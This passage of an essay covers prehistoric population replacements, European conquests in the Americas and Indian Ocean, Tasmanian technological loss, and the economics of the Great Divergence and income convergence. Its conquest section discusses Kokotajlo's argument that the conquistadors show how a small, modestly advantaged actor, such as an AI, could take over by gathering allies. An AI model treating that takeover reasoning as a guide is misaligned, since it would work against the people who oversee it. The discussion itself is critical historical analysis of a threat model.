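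The replacement was even more complete in parts of Africa, where farmers speaking Bantu languages spread east and south from the region of modern Cameroon. *Whole genomes from Angola and Mozambique inform about the origins and dispersals* estimates that its Angolan sample has 99 percent ancestry related to Bantu speakers, and its Mozambican sample 97 percent. The Tsonga and Chopi of southern Mozambique get 3 to 4 percent of their ancestry from foragers related to the Khoe-San of southern Africa. Earlier peoples survived elsewhere. *BaTwa populations from Zambia retain ancestry of past hunter-gatherer groups* lists the Khoe-San, the rainforest hunter-gatherers and the Hadza as likely descendants of the populations that were there first.

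Foragers could learn to farm, and the clearest evidence comes from the wetlands around the lower Rhine and Meuse. Farmers settled the fertile soils just to the south around 5500 BC. The wetland people took up farming only around 4200 BC and still lived mostly by hunting, fishing and gathering. They began to farm more intensively around 3000 BC, with a simple plough. Throughout, they kept about half of their forager ancestry, some 3,000 years longer than people in most of Europe did.

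Olalde and colleagues examined the Y chromosome, which passes from father to son, in 43 men, and all of them had a type found among earlier foragers. But 50 of the 71 lineages of mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mothers to their children, came from farmers. The most likely explanation is that women from farming communities joined the foragers and brought their knowledge with them.

The wetlands were rich in fish and game and poorly suited to the first farmers' methods, so foragers there had little reason to take up farming. Their delay of about 1,300 years doesn't necessarily mean they were unable to copy it. In most of Europe, foragers may have lacked time more than ability, because the farmers' growing population reached them before they had taken up farming themselves.

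### Steppe herders and the replacement of the British

The first farmers' gains were not permanent either, which matters because Hanson uses farming to test first movers' advantage. The Yamnaya, herders of the steppes north of the Black and Caspian Seas, appeared around 3300 BC. By 3000 BC they ranged from Hungary to Kazakhstan, according to *The Genetic Origin of the Indo-Europeans*. Over the next five centuries their ancestry spread through much of Europe with the makers of Corded Ware pottery.

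On the lower Rhine and Meuse, newcomers related to the Corded Ware people mixed with locals and adopted the Bell Beaker style. Their descendants crossed to Britain around 2450 BC. Olalde and colleagues estimate that these migrants replaced 90 to 100 percent of the ancestry of Britain's farmers.

The British change was also fast. For newcomers to grow from 10 to 90 percent of a population in ten generations, the ratio of newcomers to locals would have to rise by about 55 percent each generation. That suggests large-scale migration, a collapse among the locals, or both. British farmers of the time cremated their dead, which destroys DNA, so nobody knows how long the two populations lived side by side.

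Archaeologists have proposed horses, wagons and plague as explanations for the spread of steppe ancestry. The case for horses is disputed. *First bioanthropological evidence for Yamnaya horsemanship* describes five Yamnaya skeletons, dated between about 3020 and 2500 BC, with bone changes that riding can cause. But the genetic evidence in *Widespread horse-based mobility arose around 2200 bce in Eurasia* dates long-distance horse travel too late to have carried the herders into Europe. *Horse genetics, archaeology, and the beginning of riding* argues that this view defines domestication too narrowly by counting only horses with certain later mutations. People may have ridden earlier, less suitable horses.

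Ox-drawn wagons would have let herders carry food, water and shelter far from the rivers. But farmers in central Europe had wheeled vehicles at about the same time, so wagons gave the herders at most a small lead.

Plague, unlike the other two, is not a technology, but it would have helped the newcomers, as disease later did in the Americas. The number of dated human remains in much of northern Europe drops sharply between about 3300 and 2900 BC, just before the Corded Ware people arrived. *Repeated plague infections across six generations of Neolithic Farmers* connects this decline with plague, though the cause of the decline is still disputed. Plague also struck foragers. *Lethal plague outbreaks in Lake Baikal hunter-gatherers 5,500 years ago* reports the bacterium in 18 of 46 foragers from Siberia.

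A case near Paris shows that people with no new technology could replace a population in decline. Around 2900 BC, farmers from southern France and Iberia largely replaced the farmers who had built a tomb at Bury, according to *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin*. Steppe herders were not involved in this replacement.

### Knowledge that outlived its makers

The Bell Beaker people also lived mainly by farming, so farming continued after they replaced the earlier farmers. In Britain, they kept up other local traditions as well. People went on building and using Stonehenge, Avebury and Silbury Hill after the newcomers arrived, and the important cultural changes came only in the 23rd century BC. *Diachronic reuse of Neolithic burial monuments by Bronze Age newcomers* found that newcomers also buried their dead in the earlier farmers' tombs at three of twelve sites in southwestern England.

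Technology can also spread with hardly any people. Before the Bell Beaker period, villagers in the western Netherlands began to use Corded Ware pottery. Olalde and colleagues studied DNA from three people from these villages. One had no steppe ancestry, and the other two had only 12 to 16 percent of their ancestry from Corded Ware people, who were themselves only partly of steppe descent. Ancestry therefore cannot show who had which technology. A people may almost vanish while its successors keep using its techniques, in which case displacement leaves no lasting technological gap.

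The descendants of a group that learned to farm late could still share in a later expansion. An estimated 12 to 19 percent of the ancestry of the Bell Beaker people who settled Britain came from farmers of the lower Rhine and Meuse, whose forager ancestors had been among the last in western Europe to take up farming. The British farmers whom the Bell Beaker people replaced came from populations that had adopted it much earlier.

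## Conquest after long isolation: Europeans in the Americas and the Indian Ocean

In the early sixteenth century, small groups of Spaniards conquered the Aztec and Inca empires, the two largest in the Americas, and a small Portuguese force seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean. Hernán Cortés and several of his men described how they took over Mexico, whereas nobody recorded the Bell Beaker takeover of Britain.

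Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, compared the three cases in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). He was answering people who thought a single AI could take over the world only if it became more powerful than everyone else combined. He argued that the conquerors started with a tiny fraction of the world's resources, and that their technology and diplomatic skill were better than their enemies', but not by much. They also knew little about the places they invaded and fought among themselves. If he is right, a modest lead is sometimes enough to dominate others.

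### Three conquests

Cortés reached Mexico in April 1519 with eleven ships and some 550 soldiers and sailors, according to EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans*. He had 13 horses and a few cannons. He fought some of the local peoples, allied with others, and entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, an island city of more than 200,000 people. There he took the emperor, Moctezuma, hostage and ruled through him. In the summer of 1520 the city's people revolted and drove out the Spanish, who suffered heavy losses. Cortés took refuge in Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. The next year he returned with about 1,000 Spaniards, 13 small warships for the lake and a huge army of allies, and Tenochtitlan fell after a siege of two and a half months.

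Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, at the end of a civil war. He approached the emperor, Atahualpa, with promises of peace, then ambushed him and took him hostage. For months Pizarro gave orders through his prisoner. He then killed Atahualpa and took the capital, Cuzco, with the help of some Inca generals. The Spanish made Manco Inca a puppet ruler, but he later escaped and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. He could not retake the city. The Spanish did not complete their conquest until 1572.

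Portugal planned to control the Indian Ocean's trade by holding its main ports, rather than to conquer whole empires. Afonso de Albuquerque carried out most of this plan in about seven years, with a thousand or so Europeans. Like Cortés and Pizarro, he depended on local allies. In several battles his enemies had more cannons and gunpowder than he did.

### An army of allies

The tiny European forces won with the help of native allies. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, the historian Matthew Restall rejects the idea that a few vastly outnumbered Spaniards quickly brought down great empires. According to Kirkus Reviews, he estimates that 200 native soldiers fought alongside each Spaniard against the Aztecs, and that the combined force was four to five times the size of the Aztec army.

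The allies had their own aims. The archaeologist David Carballo describes in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) how the people of Tlaxcala first fought the Spanish and then joined them, bringing food, knowledge of the country and tens of thousands of experienced warriors. States in the region usually taxed the peoples they defeated and let them run their own affairs, so the Tlaxcalans had little reason to expect the direct rule that Spain later imposed, though they kept some autonomy for the rest of the century. Hundreds of thousands of other people helped Cortés by not defending the Aztecs, according to Macmillan's *Making Historical Arguments*.

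Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, agrees that allies made up most of the army and puts their share at 98 percent. He describes military takeover as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings in more allies for the next battle. On this account, the Europeans' advantages let them lead a coalition far stronger than themselves. That is still a surprising achievement, but it depended on the Aztecs having so many enemies. The number of Spaniards who landed is therefore a poor measure of how much power the conquest took.

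Kokotajlo also argues that he did not cherry-pick his cases, since the Americas had no other empires as large. But by his own estimate, between six and a dozen other expeditions wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or other causes. In 1570 the Spanish founded a mission in Virginia. Their translator, a local man named Paquiquineo, led a revolt that killed all but one of the Europeans, and Philip II canceled further exploration of that coast, according to The New York Review of Books. The Spanish may have done best against empires because they could capture the emperor and take over the existing tribute system.

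### How large the technical advantage was

Kokotajlo considers the Spanish advantage in weapons important but not overwhelming. The conquistadors' guns were slow to reload, so they fought mostly with swords. Many swapped their metal armor for Aztec cloth armor, which was more comfortable and almost as good. After reading more history, he ranked horses as their most useful technology, ahead of armor, steel weapons and guns.

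Some historians think the gap was much larger. Camilla Townsend, in an article excerpted by Hall of Maat, argues that Spanish technology was enough to ensure victory, particularly if technology includes ships, navigation and printing. One reader of the AI Impacts post quoted a military historian who put Native American armies "thousands of years behind" those of the Old World. In his view, the decisive technologies were mostly old ones such as horses, pikes and metal axes. A Roman legion that could cross the ocean would have had many of the same advantages.

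These views are easier to reconcile if we distinguish how many years ahead a group is from how much more power it has. The Spanish were thousands of years ahead in some military technologies, but they still could not hold Tenochtitlan in 1520 against people determined to drive them out.

Afonso's lead was much narrower. His opponents had guns, armor and sometimes European mercenaries, but the same military historian judged Portuguese warships practically unbeatable in the Indian Ocean. Another reader pointed to the triangular lateen sail, which let a ship make progress against the wind. The monsoon reverses direction every half year, so ships that could sail only with the wind had to wait for it to change. Kokotajlo found an account in which local sailors copied the sail within 20 years of the Portuguese arrival. A lead in one well-chosen technology seems to have been enough to take ports,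 though not the empires behind them.

### Experience and quarrels

Kokotajlo doubts that technology explains everything, and thinks that if Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, they would not have conquered Mexico. Kokotajlo concludes that the Europeans also had better strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from earlier conquests. Pizarro, for example, copied Cortés's method of capturing the emperor, while the Incas had apparently never heard of Cortés.

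Restall's account of Cortés partly undermines this explanation. According to The New York Review of Books, Restall considers him "an ordinary man of ordinary abilities" who had taken no part in the expeditions that explored or conquered the Caribbean and the mainland. If so, any advantage in experience must have belonged largely to the Spanish as a group, who had spent decades in the Caribbean. Their ignorance of Mexico also matters less, because the Aztecs knew even less about Spain, and the Spanish had local guides and translators.

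Quarrels among the conquerors did not always weaken them. Cortés had sailed without permission, and the governor of Cuba sent a force about twice the size of his to arrest him. Cortés defeated it and added the survivors to his army. The quarrel was still dangerous, because Tenochtitlan began to rebel while he was away.

### The role of disease

Matthew Barnett objected in a comment on the post that disease explains the American conquests better than technology or strategy does. The peoples of the Americas had no immunity to smallpox, measles or influenza, and by some estimates Old World diseases eventually killed 90 to 95 percent of them. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did and killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir. Their deaths led to a civil war, which Atahualpa had just won when Pizarro arrived.

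Kokotajlo replied that Afonso had won without help from disease. He also argued that even a 90 percent loss would only have reduced the Europeans' disadvantage from 10,000:1 to 1,000:1. In Mexico, Cortés had captured Moctezuma and found allies in Tlaxcala before smallpox struck. The epidemic also killed many of his allies, including Maxixcatl, a Tlaxcalan ruler who had helped make the alliance. Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests happen "in times of chaos & disruption", but later withdrew it after reading three books on the subject.

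The reply about numbers depends on a state's power falling in proportion to its population. Barnett thought power falls much faster, because an epidemic kills commanders and leaves the survivors unable to organize. The Inca civil war supports his view. The timing in Mexico supports Kokotajlo less than it first appears to, because Cortés had also lost the capital before the epidemic and won his lasting victory after it. Smallpox may not have been necessary for that victory, but the deaths over the following decades must have made it much harder to reverse.

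Other continents provide a rough test.

| Region | Contact with Europe and Asia before 1492 | Did disease favor the Europeans? | Large inland conquests by Europeans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico and Peru | Almost none | Yes | Within decades |
| India | Constant | No | From the mid-eighteenth century |
| Interior of tropical Africa | Some, through trade | No, it killed many of them | Mostly late nineteenth century |

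Barnett took Africa as evidence for the importance of disease, since many African societies had no better technology than the Aztecs yet stayed independent for centuries longer. Kokotajlo replied that if malaria kept Europeans out, Africa does not show that their weapons and skill were too weak. This is a fair reply, but it does not explain Asia, where Europeans had a similar advantage at sea and took ports long before they built inland empires. Industrial weapons and transport helped extend those later conquests.

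### What isolation did

Comparing the Americas with the Indian Ocean cannot separate the effects of disease from those of technology, because isolation had made the Americas vulnerable to both. Their peoples had been almost completely cut off from Europe, Asia and Africa for more than 10,000 years. In the Old World, iron, horses and gunpowder spread from one society to the next, so no society there stayed thousands of years behind all its neighbors in everything that mattered in war. The same contact spread diseases, and the survivors acquired some immunity. These technologies and diseases reached the Americas together, when Europeans arrived.

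The Aztecs could not copy steel or cavalry they had never seen. Isolation can therefore let a technological gap grow very wide, but the size of the gap doesn't show whether it is permanent.

The Tasmanians are the most extreme case. Their ancestors walked from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans began to arrive in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians used only about 24 kinds of tool, while the peoples across the strait had hundreds more. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) that the Tasmanians had lost old skills as well as missing out on new ones. At one site, people left one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, one for every 15 about 4,000 years ago, and none soon afterward.

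Henrich explained these losses with a model in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. A typical copy is worse than the original by an amount α, but the results vary, with a spread of β, and a lucky few learners do better than the person they copied. In a larger group, the best of these lucky results is likely to be better. If N is the number of learners, average skill changes in each generation by

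−α + β(0.577 + ln N).

Suppose β is 1 and α is 8 for a difficult skill, such as making a fine net. With 4,000 learners, average skill rises by about 0.9 each generation. With 800, which is Henrich's rough estimate for Tasmania, it falls by about 0.7. For an easier skill with an α of 6, 800 learners are enough for steady improvement. A population that suddenly becomes isolated can therefore lose its hardest techniques while improving its simple ones.

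The foragers of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, seem to support this explanation. Their climate was similar to Tasmania's or harsher, but they had bows, fishing nets, sewn clothing and bone-tipped arrows that took 14 steps to make. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with larger groups to the north.

### Objections to the Tasmanian model

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) argued in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* that the model does not fit Tasmania. Bone points, which were easy to make, are the only kind of artifact the Tasmanians are known to have given up. The islanders kept making woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which were harder to make. The critics also doubted that people in small societies copy the best performer, since many learn mainly from their parents. Of eight studies that tested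 population size alongside another possible cause, only two found that larger populations had more complex technology.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that many of the negative studies had counted the wrong population. A small group that often meets its neighbors can learn from all of them, so the group's own size is a poor measure of how many people its members can learn from. They added that the model still works if people learn mostly from their parents and only sometimes from the best performer, and that it fails only if people never learn from anyone but their parents.

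Experiments on whether larger groups build up more skill have given mixed results. Henrich and colleagues cite several in which they did. But in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, a later experiment with paper planes, flight distances improved when each participant could learn from one earlier participant, but not when they could learn from two or four. Too many examples may have overloaded participants' memories.

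The evidence that isolation stopped the Tasmanians from getting new techniques is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it made them lose old ones. In either case, the gap did not come from an inability to learn. Henrich himself notes that European practices spread rapidly among the Tasmanians after contact. Inside Story describes how a film used the story of isolation and decline to support the false claim that the Tasmanians had died out. Their descendants still live in Tasmania.

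### How quickly others took up horses and guns

The Aztec capital fell little more than two years after Cortés landed. Peoples who had more time usually learned to use the newcomers' weapons. According to one reader of Kokotajlo's post, even the Incas did better in open battle once they were more used to horses.

The Mapuche of southern Chile had more time. Lautaro, one of their leaders, had served the Spanish governor Pedro de Valdivia and learned how the Spanish handled horses. In 1553 his forces killed Valdivia in battle. By the end of the century the Mapuche had cavalry, and after an uprising in 1598 they drove the Spanish from their towns south of the Biobío River. Spain recognized their independence by treaty in 1641, and they kept it until the Chilean army occupied their land in the second half of the nineteenth century.

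The Comanche of North America got horses that originally came from Spanish settlements, and by the middle of the eighteenth century they were the strongest power on the southern Great Plains. They bought guns from traders and raided deep into Mexico in the 1830s and 1840s. The United States did not force the last independent bands onto a reservation until 1875.

Guns briefly gave one Māori group in New Zealand a lead over the others. Hongi Hika, a chief of the northern Ngāpuhi people, returned from a trip to England and Australia in 1821 with several hundred muskets and used them in devastating attacks on his rivals. The survivors hurried to buy their own, and by the late 1830s most groups had guns. Māori builders also redesigned their forts to withstand gunfire. At Gate Pā in 1864, about 230 defenders sheltered in trenches and bunkers through a heavy bombardment, then beat back an assault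 by a British force of about 1,700.

The Mapuche, the Comanche and the Māori all learned to use the new weapons within a few generations at most, but they did not build the industries that produced them. They could breed horses, but they had to buy or capture most of their guns and powder. Their opponents could also draw on far larger populations, and all three peoples eventually lost most of their land.

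The most lasting losses were lives and land, and settlers rarely gave back the land they had taken. Spain's rule was less durable, ending in Mexico and Peru in the 1820s, about three centuries after Cortés and Pizarro had seized them.

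## The Industrial Revolution and the gap between rich and poor countries

As Spanish rule in Mexico and Peru ended, a different kind of gap was opening. British firms were spinning cotton by machine, smelting iron with coke instead of charcoal and driving machinery with steam, and incomes in Britain were pulling away from those in most of the world. In 1820, the average income in the countries that the economic historian Angus Maddison classed as Western was 1.9 times the average elsewhere. By 2000 it was 7.2 times, according to Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*

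Historians call this the Great Divergence, and no other divergence is as well measured. Europeans conquered much of Asia and Africa while the gap grew. The two ratios somewhat exaggerate the change because Maddison's Western group includes Japan, which was rich by 2000 but was poor in 1820, when nobody would have put it in that group.

### Incomes and shares of output since 1700

The table gives Maddison's estimates of income per person from *Contours of the World Economy* (2007), in US dollars at 1990 prices, with shares of world output in brackets. Western Europe includes Britain.

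| Year | Britain | Western Europe | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | $1,250 (3%) | $1,000 (22%) | $600 (22%) | $550 (24%) |
| 1820 | $1,710 (5%) | $1,200 (23%) | $600 (33%) | $530 (16%) |
| 1870 | $3,190 (9%) | $1,960 (33%) | $530 (17%) | $530 (12%) |
| 1913 | $4,920 (8%) | $3,460 (33%) | $550 (9%) | $670 (7%) |
| 1950 | $6,940 (7%) | $4,580 (26%) | $450 (5%) | $620 (4%) |
| 2003 | $21,310 (3%) | $19,910 (19%) | $4,800 (15%) | $2,160 (6%) |

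In these figures, China and India fell behind mainly because their incomes stagnated. Income per person in China was slightly lower in 1913 than in 1700, while in Britain it had almost quadrupled. China has since regained much of its share of world output. The International Monetary Fund, which adjusts for prices differently, now puts China's share at about a fifth and India's at more than 8 percent.

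Maddison's early figures for Asia are rough, and later research has revised them. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues estimated in 2015 that Indian incomes were already falling in the seventeenth century. They estimated that income per person in India was over 60 percent of the British level in 1600 and less than 15 percent in 1871.

How much Britain gained depends on the starting date and the measure. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay on the economics of advanced AI, gives an eightfold rise in Britain's share of world output during the Industrial Revolution. Maddison's figures show a rise that large only if one starts in 1500, when the share was 1.1 percent. From 1700 to 1870 the share roughly tripled. Nearly half of that increase came from Britain's growing share of the world's population, the only part that Hanson's count of descendants would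 include. Britain's share of world manufacturing rose much more steeply, from 1.9 percent in 1750 to 22.9 percent in 1880, as the historian Paul Bairoch estimated.

The starting date matters for Forethought's argument. The essay suggests that a gain like Britain's could raise the US share of world output from about 25 percent to about 70 percent, enough to outgrow everyone else. If American output only tripled relative to the rest of the world's, the US share would be 50 percent.

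### Why Britain and not China

Kenneth Pomeranz argued in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that the richest part of China, the Yangzi delta, was about as prosperous as England until late in the eighteenth century. Both were running short of land for food, fuel and fiber. He thought England escaped this limit because it had coal close to its industries and because the Americas supplied cotton, sugar and timber, much of it from slave plantations. By 1830, Britain would have needed more than 20 million acres of extra pasture to replace its American cotton with wool. China's largest coal deposits were far from the delta, and China had no equivalent of the Americas.

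Critics have mostly disputed Pomeranz's date for the divergence. In 2011, Robert Allen and colleagues compared wages and found that eighteenth-century laborers in Chinese cities lived about as well as those in the poorer parts of Europe, but much worse than those in London or Amsterdam. Broadberry, Guan and Li concluded in 2018 that even the Yangzi delta was well behind by 1750. Pomeranz has since moved the start of the divergence back to between 1700 and 1750. Joel Mokyr disagrees more about the cause, and gives most weight to a European culture in which scientists and craftsmen shared useful knowledge.

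If coal and wages mattered most, then many countries were slow to copy Britain because copying was not yet profitable. Allen estimated that a spinning jenny, an early hand-powered machine, returned about 38 percent a year on its cost in Britain and 2.5 percent in France, but lost money in India, where labor was cheap compared with machines. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider have since found that British spinners, mostly women and children, earned far less than Allen assumed, so his estimate for Britain may be too high. But his general point affects how we date Britain's lead, because an Indian workshop that ignored the jenny in 1780 was not failing to catch up. Low-wage countries had a clear motive to copy only when later machines became productive enough to be profitable there, which for much of the world was well into the nineteenth century.

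### The countries that caught up

Several countries closed the gap with Britain, and the United States overtook it. The next table gives income per person as a percentage of Britain's, again from Maddison's estimates.

| | 1870 | 1913 | 1950 | 1973 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 84 | 86 | 79 | 101 | 100 |
| Germany | 58 | 74 | 56 | 100 | 90 |
| United States | 77 | 108 | 138 | 139 | 136 |
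| Japan | 23 | 28 | 28 | 95 | 100 |
| South Korea | 19 | 18 | 12 | 23 | 74 |
| China | 17 | 11 | 6 | 7 | 23 |

Belgium was the first country in continental Europe to industrialize. William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, was building spinning machines there by about 1800, despite Britain's bans on exporting machinery. Germany started later but was making more than twice as much steel as Britain by 1913. The United States passed Britain in income per person around 1900.

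Japan's new government began importing Western machines and engineers soon after it took power in 1868. Japan industrialized quickly enough to defeat Russia in 1905, yet by 1950 its income relative to Britain's had hardly changed, partly because of damage from the Second World War. Its income then rose from 28 to 95 percent of Britain's in 23 years. South Korea began growing rapidly in the 1960s, and China did after its 1978 reforms. A chart in Forethought's essay shows South Korea level with Japan in 2022, at about $47,000 per person, compared with about $52,000 in the United States, $19,000 in China and $7,000 in India.

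The later a successful follower started, the faster it usually grew. The World Bank calculated in 1991 that Britain took 58 years from 1780 to double its output per person, the United States 47 years from 1839, Japan 34 from 1885 and South Korea 11 from 1966. Economists call this catch-up growth, and it is possible because followers can buy or copy techniques that already work, while a country at the frontier has to discover new ones.

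For most of the past two centuries, the poorest countries did not grow fastest, although they should have if copying is easier than inventing. They may have received the new technologies too late, or made less use of them once they arrived.

### How economists measure adoption lags

An adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country. Records of first use are often missing, so Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated the lags from how use grew afterward. They covered 15 technologies in 166 countries and found an average lag of 45 years, with shorter lags for newer technologies.

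The method relies on a regularity in the data. If we plot the use of a technology, such as the number of telephone lines, on a logarithmic scale, it rises steeply after the technology arrives and then flattens. The curve has much the same shape in every country. It lies further to the right where the technology arrived later, and lower down where people use less of it. Leaving out adjustments for income, the equation is

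log of use = a + bt + c × ln(t − τ − D),

where t is the year, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. The numbers b and c are the same for every country, while a and D vary.

Suppose a technology invented in 1885 reaches one country after 10 years and another after 50. By 1945, the first country has had it for 50 years and the second for 10. Over the next decade, the logarithm on the right rises by ln(60 ÷ 50) = 0.18 in the first country and by ln(20 ÷ 10) = 0.69 in the second. A curve that is still flattening quickly therefore indicates that the technology arrived recently, even if nobody recorded the date.

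Comin and Mestieri applied this method to 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 42 years. The average was 130 years for mechanized spindles (which date from 1779), 47 for electricity, 14 for personal computers and 6 for the internet. The method gave plausible and precise results for only about two-thirds of the country-technology pairs. The averages for recent inventions may also be too low, because a technology from 1983 has not existed long enough for anyone to adopt it 50 years late.

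Even so, the lags shrank most in the countries that used to wait longest. By the study's trend estimates, a technology invented in 1820 reached Western countries after about 37 years and other countries after about 79. For a technology invented in 1983, the lags are about 11 and 14 years. If income depended only on how early countries got new technologies, the income gap should have almost disappeared.

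### The same technology, used less

Incomes stayed apart because countries differed in how much they used a technology once they had it. Comin and Mestieri call this the intensity of use, and estimate it from the height of each adoption curve after allowing for the size of the economy and the date the technology arrived. On their trend line, non-Western countries used technologies invented in 1820 about 55 percent as intensively as Western countries did, and those invented in 1983 only about a quarter as intensively. Individual countries and technologies vary widely around this trend.

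Cotton mills in many countries were already running similar equipment by 1910, much of it British, but their productivity differed widely. The economic historian Gregory Clark calculated that one mill worker in New England did as much work as 1.5 British workers, 2.3 German ones or nearly six in Japan, India or China. Clark attributed the differences to local culture, an explanation many economists doubt. Japan's disadvantage was not permanent, and in the 1930s the country became the world's largest exporter of cotton cloth.

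A growth model shows how such differences can keep incomes apart indefinitely. In Comin and Mestieri's version, the long-run ratio of Western to non-Western income is

exp(g × L + i ÷ 0.7),

where g is the yearly growth of the technological frontier, L is the difference in adoption lags, and i is the difference in the logarithm of intensity. The division by 0.7 reflects the extra equipment and materials that a more productive economy can afford. Before the Industrial Revolution, with g at 0.2 percent, L at 42.5 years and i at 0.6, the ratio is about 2.5. Nearly all of it comes from intensity. Being 42 years behind costs a country less than a tenth of its income when the frontier hardly moves.

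Once the frontier grows by 2 percent a year, the same 42-year delay by itself would make the West 2.3 times as rich as the rest. This is why late arrival accounts for about half of the nineteenth-century divergence in the model. But putting the trend lines' 1983 values into the equation gives a ratio of about 8, and again almost all of it comes from how intensively countries use technology. Every country in the model eventually grows at the same 2 percent, so the gap stops widening, but it does not close unless the poorer countries begin to use technology more intensively.

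In the simulation, the ratio of incomes grew by a factor of 2.95 between 1820 and 2000, about three-quarters of the actual increase. If intensity had stayed at its pre-industrial level, the ratio in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820. Comin and Mestieri do not try to identify the cause of low intensity, which might be bad roads, scarce credit, taxes or politicians who protect older industries. They point out that the usual explanations fit badly, because geography has not changed and the quality of institutions has become more similar across countries.

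Using another dataset, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries' use of a typical technology converges by about 4 percent a year, and three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. This is compatible with the earlier finding because late adopters make up much of the difference as a technology spreads, while intensity measures the difference that remains afterward. New technologies also keep arriving, so a country may be catching up on tractors while it falls behind on computers.

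The newest estimates suggest that the trend in intensity may have reversed, at least for mobile phones. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the data to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years and an average intensity in developing economies of 53 percent of the level in advanced ones. Intensity still diverged for technologies from before 1990, though more slowly than in the earlier study. It converged for the three later technologies, the second, third and fourth generations of mobile networks, and developing economies reached 135 percent of the advanced level for the fourth generation. But the data for these networks count the people who live within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone, which is closer to a measure of arrival than of use.

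### Convergence since about 1990

Incomes also began to converge, after decades in which they had not. Economists call it unconditional convergence when poorer countries grow faster than richer ones on average. The ratio of incomes in the richest countries to those in the poorest rose about fivefold between 1870 and 1990, according to a study by Lant Pritchett cited in *Converging to Convergence* (Kremer, Willis and You, 2021).

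Kremer and colleagues repeated the test for every ten-year period since 1960. Between 1985 and 1995, incomes diverged by 0.5 percent a year. Between 2005 and 2015, they converged by 0.7 percent a year. The change did not depend on any one region, and it remained when the researchers excluded countries rich in natural resources, so a commodity boom does not fully explain it. The researchers acknowledged that the change might still be temporary.

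Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian (2021), in *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence*, found the same reversal in three separate datasets. American income per person was 17 times India's in 1950, nearly 30 times in 1990 and 9 times in 2017. Middle-income countries grew fastest, and the share of low-income countries with negative average growth fell from 42 percent in the 1980s to 16 percent in the 2000s and 2010s. But between 2000 and 2019 the typical country closed only about 0.4 percent of its remaining gap each year. At that rate, closing half of the gap would take about 170 years.

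Acemoglu and Molina (2021), in *Comment on "Converging to Convergence"*, reanalyzed the data and found no major shift toward convergence. They argue in *Converging to Converge?* that the apparent shift comes from leaving out country fixed effects, which are terms that allow for each country's own lasting advantages and handicaps. With fixed effects, the test measures whether a country is approaching its own long-run level of income, which may be far below America's. Kremer and colleagues reply that this removes the differences that a study of convergence should examine. The test without fixed effects is more useful for judging whether the gap is permanent, because a country that reaches a low long-run income has not caught up with richer ones. However, *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited* (2026), which uses newer statistical methods, also finds little evidence that incomes are converging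 across countries.

Trouble in rich countries may also have helped narrow the gap. Imam (2026), in *Convergence from Above*, compared countries' incomes with what their investment, population and education would predict. Those above the predicted level tended to grow slowly afterward. Imam estimates that this slow growth accounts for about a third of the convergence between 1960 and 2019. Patel and colleagues attribute more of the convergence to faster growth in poor countries.

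Poor countries have made the least progress in catching up in manufacturing, where the divergence began. Dani Rodrik's influential 2013 study found strong convergence in factory productivity, which implied that poor countries could catch up by moving workers into industry. *Unconditional Convergence in Manufacturing* (Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi, 2026) attributes that result largely to the data, which came from surveys that often missed small firms and unregistered workers. If a factory reports its output but hides some of its workers, its productivity looks higher than it is. Using fuller data for 68 countries between 1990 and 2018, the paper finds modest convergence in farming, market services and the economy as a whole, but none in manufacturing.

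### The slowdown since 2015

Convergence has weakened in the most recent data. Development economists Paul and Sumner measured inequality between countries with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all countries have the same average income and approaches 1 when one country has all the income. With each country counted once, the coefficient fell from about 0.60 in 1990 to 0.52 in 2015 and has been flat since. With countries weighted by population, it fell from 0.68 to 0.44 before leveling off.

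Without China and India, the weighted figure rose from about 0.55 in 1990 to over 0.62 in 2024. Paul and Sumner conclude that global convergence was largely due to these two countries. This holds for the weighted measure, but two countries out of more than a hundred cannot explain much of the fall in the unweighted one. Many small countries also gained ground before 2015, while several populous ones did not.

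The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026) projects that by 2028 developing economies other than China and India will together have gone nearly a decade without narrowing the gap in income per person. Fortune (2026) reported from the same edition that nearly half of all developing economies have failed to narrow it since 2019. The pandemic, debt and higher energy prices from this year's closure of the Strait of Hormuz explain part of this, so the slowdown may be temporary. China and India are still catching up. The Bank forecasts 2026 growth of 4.2 percent for China and 6.6 percent for India, compared with 1.5 percent for advanced economies.

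### Technology in 1500 and income today

Some economists trace today's gap to differences much older than the Industrial Revolution. In *Was the Wealth of Nations Determined in 1000 BC?* (2010), Diego Comin, William Easterly and Erick Gong recorded which technologies people in the territories of modern countries had in 1000 BC, at the start of the first century AD and in 1500. Their list for 1500 included ships that could cross oceans, firearms, printing, the plough and the use of iron. Places with more of these technologies in 1500 tend to be richer now. The study's explanation is that each technology makes the next one easier to adopt, so an early lead can last for centuries.

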